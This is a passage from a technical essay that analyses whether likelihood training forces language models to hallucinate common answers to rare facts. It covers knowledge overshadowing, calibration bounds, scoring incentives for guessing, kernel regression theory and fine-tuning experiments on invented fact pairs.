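This is lowest when *q* = *m*/(*m* + 1). The table shows the remaining loss at that point in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural.

| Imbalance ratio | Probability of the right answer to the rare question | Total loss | Average loss per example |
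|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10:1 | 9.1% | 3.35 | 0.30 |
| 100:1 | 1.0% | 5.61 | 0.056 |
| 1,000:1 | 0.1% | 7.91 | 0.008 |

As in the example of the two greetings, the average gain from using the distinguishing token shrinks as the imbalance grows, but it never reaches zero. The total gain rises, because a model that ignores the token assigns more and more probability to the wrong answer to the rare question.

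The relevant column depends on what else changes with the ratio of common to rare statements. In a text of fixed length, adding common statements leaves less room for rare ones, so learning the distinction reduces total loss by less. But Zhang and colleagues kept one rare statement in each set and added common ones. Each rare statement therefore appeared equally often in training at 10:1 and 100:1, and learning it could reduce total loss slightly more at 100:1. Because the rare statements had not become less frequent in absolute terms, the rise in the hallucination rate came from competition with the common ones.

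### Why trained models miss the minimum

According to the 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, training on random tokens continued "until the model converges", but the error rates suggest that the models were still far from the lowest possible loss. At a ratio of 100:1, after 40 passes over statements that included the right answers, Llama-2-7B gave the common answer to rare event-time questions about 70% as often as to common ones. If the program always picked the most probable token, the model gave the right token a probability of at most one half in each such error. Its loss on that token was then at least 0.69 nats, when it could have been zero.

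Lack of room is an unlikely explanation. The whole event-time set has 1,980 statements, and Llama-2-7B has seven billion parameters.

Too little training is a more plausible explanation. In a simplified model, the common answer has a score *s* that both questions share, and the rare question adds an adjustment *c*. The probability of the common answer is σ(*s*) for the common question and σ(*s* + *c*) for the rare one, where σ is the S-shaped curve Smith and colleagues used. The common examples push *s* up to roughly ln *m*, where the rare example's pull starts to balance theirs. Getting the rare question right then requires *c* to fall below about −ln *m*, but a single rare example can move *c* only a limited amount in each pass.

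The number of passes needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the imbalance ratio, so it is about twice as large at 100:1 as at 10:1. If training stops after a fixed number of passes, more exceptions remain unlearned at higher ratios. This could produce a rise like the one Zhang and colleagues found, even though the objective favours the right answer throughout. A real model has far more than two adjustable numbers, so this is only a possible explanation.

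The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into parameter updates, can also affect how quickly a model learns exceptions. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the average loss, so a parameter that matters for one example in 101 moves slowly. Adam, a widely used alternative, partly offsets this by dividing each step by a running estimate of the usual size of that parameter's gradients. Models trained with the two optimisers on the same likelihood objective can therefore make different errors if training stops early.

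Weight decay changes the objective by penalizing large parameters. In the simplified model, it adds (λ/2)(*s*² + *c*²) to the loss. The next table gives the probability of the *common* answer to the *rare* question at the new minimum.

| Strength of the penalty, λ | 10:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 48% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% |

The penalty suppresses the exception first, because a large *c* lowers the loss on only one example, while a large *s* lowers it on many. This offers a simpler explanation for why stronger weight decay increased the hallucination rate in the 2024 experiments, an increase that Zhang and colleagues attributed to better generalisation.

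Weight decay probably can't explain their main results, though. With their usual settings, each update would shrink a parameter by about one part in ten million if the decay acted on it directly. Even 79,200 updates, enough for 40 passes over all 1,980 statements one at a time, would shrink it by less than 1%.

### Facts the text never states

Some errors follow from likelihood training, but they concern facts missing from the training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. They assume ideal training data, with *n* independently drawn documents, no false statements and at most one such fact per document. The model generates text without a prompt.

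Kalai and Vempala's result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For language models, the result concerns calibration on pieces of information instead of individual tokens. If a calibrated model generates each of a group of statements with a certain probability, those statements should appear in natural text about that often on average.

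A model that only repeated its training text would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated. New documents often contain facts missing from the training text, and this model would give them zero probability. A calibrated model has to reserve some probability for new facts. It can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods.

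The share of training facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how much probability the model must reserve. With at least 99% probability over possible training sets, the simplest version of the bound is

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The last term is only 0.007 for a million documents. The term before it is tiny for lunches, which have very many false versions, but not for birthdays. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, it equals 0.82, so the bound would be useless if 20% of birthdays appeared once. The paper's text also gives the constant in this term as 60, which would leave a lower limit of about 3.5% in the same example, before the other corrections.

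The limit of about 20% for birthdays comes from the later paper by Kalai and colleagues, which has a much smaller correction. They compare writing valid statements with classifying statements as valid or false. A language model can act as a classifier if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. On a test set with equal parts valid statements and random errors, they show that

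error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ errors) − miscalibration

For birthdays the model has no information about, the classifier can only guess, so it is wrong half the time. The first term is then 100%, and the correction for the number of possible dates is only about 0.3 percentage points. The later analysis also covers prompts, as well as answers such as "I don't know".

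Both results depend on calibration, which likelihood training encourages. Kalai and Vempala note that simple adjustments can calibrate a badly calibrated predictor while also lowering its cross-entropy loss. Post-training can make a model less calibrated. They cite OpenAI data showing that this happened to GPT-4, whose post-training also reduced hallucinations.

Neither bound includes the number of parameters. Training a larger model on the same text leaves the share of facts seen only once unchanged. The larger model may also be better calibrated, which would make the limit apply more strictly. More text can help with particular facts, but Kalai and Vempala point out that in many long-tailed collections the share of items seen once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

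Kalai and Vempala's bounds assume that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. A surname that hints at a birthplace violates this assumption, although a weaker version of the result allows some variation in these probabilities. *Innovation* (2026), which restates and extends their results, points out that the bounds also need an assumption about how probability is spread across unseen facts. Without it, the error term grows with the size of the training text, and the bounds become useless once the text is large enough.

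More importantly for overshadowing, the theory uses facts seen once only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data. The model can still memorise every fact it has seen. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear more than once, and suggest that false references to published papers may instead come from limited capacity. They also show that a nearly calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the lower limit, so the theory doesn't require many errors beyond that limit.

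The bounds also don't predict which false statements a model will make. A model that picked wrong birthdays uniformly at random would satisfy them as well as one that always chose a popular date. The bounds therefore show that a calibrated base model must make some factual errors, but not that those errors must favour common answers.

### Why models guess instead of declining

A model could avoid errors on missing facts by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. When a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that declines whenever it is unsure, and developers who select models by such scores will favour the one that guesses.

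A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the guess is right with probability *p*, guessing pays only if

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

A one-point penalty makes declining the better choice below 50%, and a three-point penalty raises the threshold to 75%.

Frequency-based guesses are especially hard to discourage with penalties for wrong answers because they are often right. In the experiments with invented people, a surname could predict an attribute with at least 90% accuracy. A penalty of less than nine points would still reward the model for guessing from such a surname. Raising the penalty would therefore stop many random guesses about birthdays before it stopped guesses based on strong correlations.

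A larger model may know more answers and so need to guess less often, but when it is unsure, the scoring rule gives it the same incentive to guess as a smaller one. Developers can change that incentive for models of any size. In Li's test, two Gemini models with nearly equal accuracy declined to answer at very different rates.

### What happens when a correlation is useful

The theorem by Wang and colleagues deals more directly with the direction of the errors. It concerns kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label by combining the labels of training points according to how similar the points are. The points lie on a high-dimensional sphere and have labels of 1 or −1. On part of the sphere, called the correlation region, a point's position predicts its label with 99% accuracy. On most of the rest, the two labels are equally likely.

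The size of a prediction indicates confidence, so 0.98 is confident and 0 is not. The researchers consider a learner that fits every training label exactly but still generalises well. As the number of training points *N* grows, its average confidence at any given point satisfies the following limits with high probability:

- in the correlation region: confidence ≥ 0.98 − U
- in the random region: confidence ≤ U

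U shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, so the learner is confident about new points in the correlation region even though it has never seen their labels. A detector that flags only low-confidence answers will miss the errors there.

The proof assumes that the kernel, which measures the similarity between two points, depends only on their difference and changes smoothly enough. It also assumes that the kernel can represent the true relationship between position and label, and that the training points determine a unique solution. Finally, either the number of points must grow at certain rates relative to the number of dimensions, or the kernel must combine a smooth component with a very narrow spike.

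Comparing this learner with two others that Wang and colleagues analyse separates errors on new cases from errors on exceptions in the training data:

| Learner | Exceptions in the training data | New cases in the correlation region |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the data with a penalty on complex solutions | Gives the common label | Confidently gives the common label |
| Fits every training label and generalises | Gives the right label | Confidently gives the common label |
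| Counts only almost identical points as similar | Gives the right label | Has little confidence in any label |

Only the learner with the penalty gets the exceptions wrong after seeing them, which is the kind of error Zhang and colleagues describe. A learner can use a correlation on new cases without forgetting the exceptions, as the middle learner does. The last learner avoids the correlation altogether, so it can't generalise.

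Using the correlation isn't necessarily a fault. In this setup, a confident answer about a new point in the correlation region is right 99% of the time. The theorem explains why errors in the remaining 1% are hard to detect, but a learner that ignored the correlation would make far more mistakes if it had to answer.

The result applies only indirectly to language models, because the kernel regression it covers minimises squared error instead of cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues extend the argument to very wide neural networks, including transformers, the design behind most language models, but only when training behaves like kernel regression. In their test of a small neural network, detection worsened as the correlation region grew. Neither result shows whether larger language models rely more on correlations.

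### The same objective with different text

Xiao Zhang and colleagues found that changing the text or the training procedure made a large difference even when the objective stayed the same, which suggests that likelihood training alone does not determine the bias. They invented 20 pairs of facts, such as "the capital of Andoria is Copperton" and "Copperton is famous for its lion", and fine-tuned existing models on two kinds of text.

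The narrative text stated each fact directly, in ten wordings. The referencing text linked the two names in each fact only through a temporary detail. For example, it might say that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and then that the capital of France is green. Paris appears with France no more often than London or Rome does, so a model can't learn the fact by counting how often names appear together.

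The researchers then compared the probability of the city after "The capital city of Andoria is" with its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". Models trained on the narrative text gave the city nearly the same probability in both cases. They had learned to associate the two names but largely ignored "not", much as OLMo-7B did when it answered a negated question with "Einstein". Models trained on the referencing text distinguished the two sentences.

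The table gives accuracy in percent. Each two-step question combines both facts in a pair, as in "Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?"

| Model and training text | Direct questions | Multiple choice | Two-step questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B, narrative | 100 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, referencing | 100 | 98.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, narrative | 100 | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, referencing | 97.5 | 100 | 91.2 |
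| Gemma 7B, narrative | 100 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 7B, referencing | 95.0 | 98.8 | 81.2 |

All three models answered direct questions almost perfectly after either kind of training, so a test with only direct questions would have missed the difference. The larger Llama model did no better than the smaller one after narrative training. However, the researchers updated all the parameters of the smaller model but trained only a small set of added parameters for the larger one, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

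The advantage was smaller on real facts recently added to Wikipedia. On questions that needed several steps, the referencing text raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.6% for the smaller Llama model and from 77.9% to 85.7% for the larger one.

Xiao Zhang and colleagues also improved the results without changing the text. They found that the models stored co-occurrence mainly in their middle layers and the more flexible form of the facts in the lowest third of the layers. After training on the narrative text, they reset the upper two thirds to their values from before that training, then trained on the same text again. For Llama 3 8B, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% and two-step accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lowest third from the start didn't produce a similar gain.

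Their explanation is that co-occurrence alone can minimise the loss on the narrative text, after which the loss drives no further learning. Resetting the upper layers raises the loss again, so the lower layers learn more. The objective doesn't favour learning either co-occurrence or the fact itself, because the narrative text never includes a case, such as a negated sentence, where the two would predict different words.

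These experiments show that models trained with the same objective, and with almost the same accuracy on direct questions, can differ greatly in how much they rely on co-occurrence. The experiments had no competing common and rare answers, so they don't show that either method reduces overshadowing.

### Which errors likelihood training requires

Likelihood training requires a model to use correlations when it lacks the fact. Suppose 90% of people with a certain surname were born in Russia, and a model finds no other clue to where one of them was born. It minimizes its expected loss by giving Russia a probability of 90%. A larger model can't do better unless it finds another clue in the question or the text.

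The number of frequency-driven errors depends on how the program picks its answers. If it always picks the most probable one, it answers "Russia" for all 100 such people and gets ten wrong, all of them frequency-driven errors. If it samples according to the probabilities, it wrongly answers "Russia" about nine times, but most of its ten other answers are also wrong. Always picking the most probable answer nearly halves the total number of errors but slightly increases the number of frequency-driven ones. Declining to answer or looking up the fact would avoid both kinds of error.

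When the text did state a fact and the question contains the distinguishing token, the loss is lowest if the model uses that token, so a persistent error must have another cause. Training may have stopped too early, a penalty may have outweighed the benefit of learning the exception, or a small model may have used its capacity for something else. The model may also have stored the fact but failed to recall it, in which case reasoning can sometimes recover it without further training.

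This makes the strong version of Zhang and colleagues' claim unlikely. Their experiments show that overshadowing is common under the training procedures they used, but not that every model trained to maximise likelihood must have it. A weaker version may still be true, in which training reliably leads large models to solutions that get rare statements right as worded in the training text but fall back on the common answer when the wording changes. The loss on the training text wouldn't reveal this.

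### Testing models after they have learned the exceptions

To decide between these possibilities, researchers could repeat the overshadowing experiments with several sizes of one model family, with and without weight decay and with different optimisers, and keep training until the loss on the rare answers is close to zero. They could then ask each model the rare questions in their original wording and in new wordings that keep the distinguishing condition.

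If the models answer both the original and the new wordings correctly, the earlier errors came from incomplete training. If they answer the original wording correctly but give the common answer to the new ones, they have memorised the exceptions without learning to apply them. Adding varied or indirect statements of the rare facts to the training text would show whether different text can fix this.

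The strongest evidence for Zhang and colleagues' view would be that larger models give the common answers to the reworded questions more often than smaller ones, despite having the same low loss on the rare statements, and that this holds across optimisers and kinds of text. If some ordinary training procedure instead pushes the rate of common answers towards zero, likelihood training doesn't fix the bias in place. The experiment is feasible for small models, since Zhang and colleagues needed about 40 hours on four GPUs to train Phi-2 on their random-token data.
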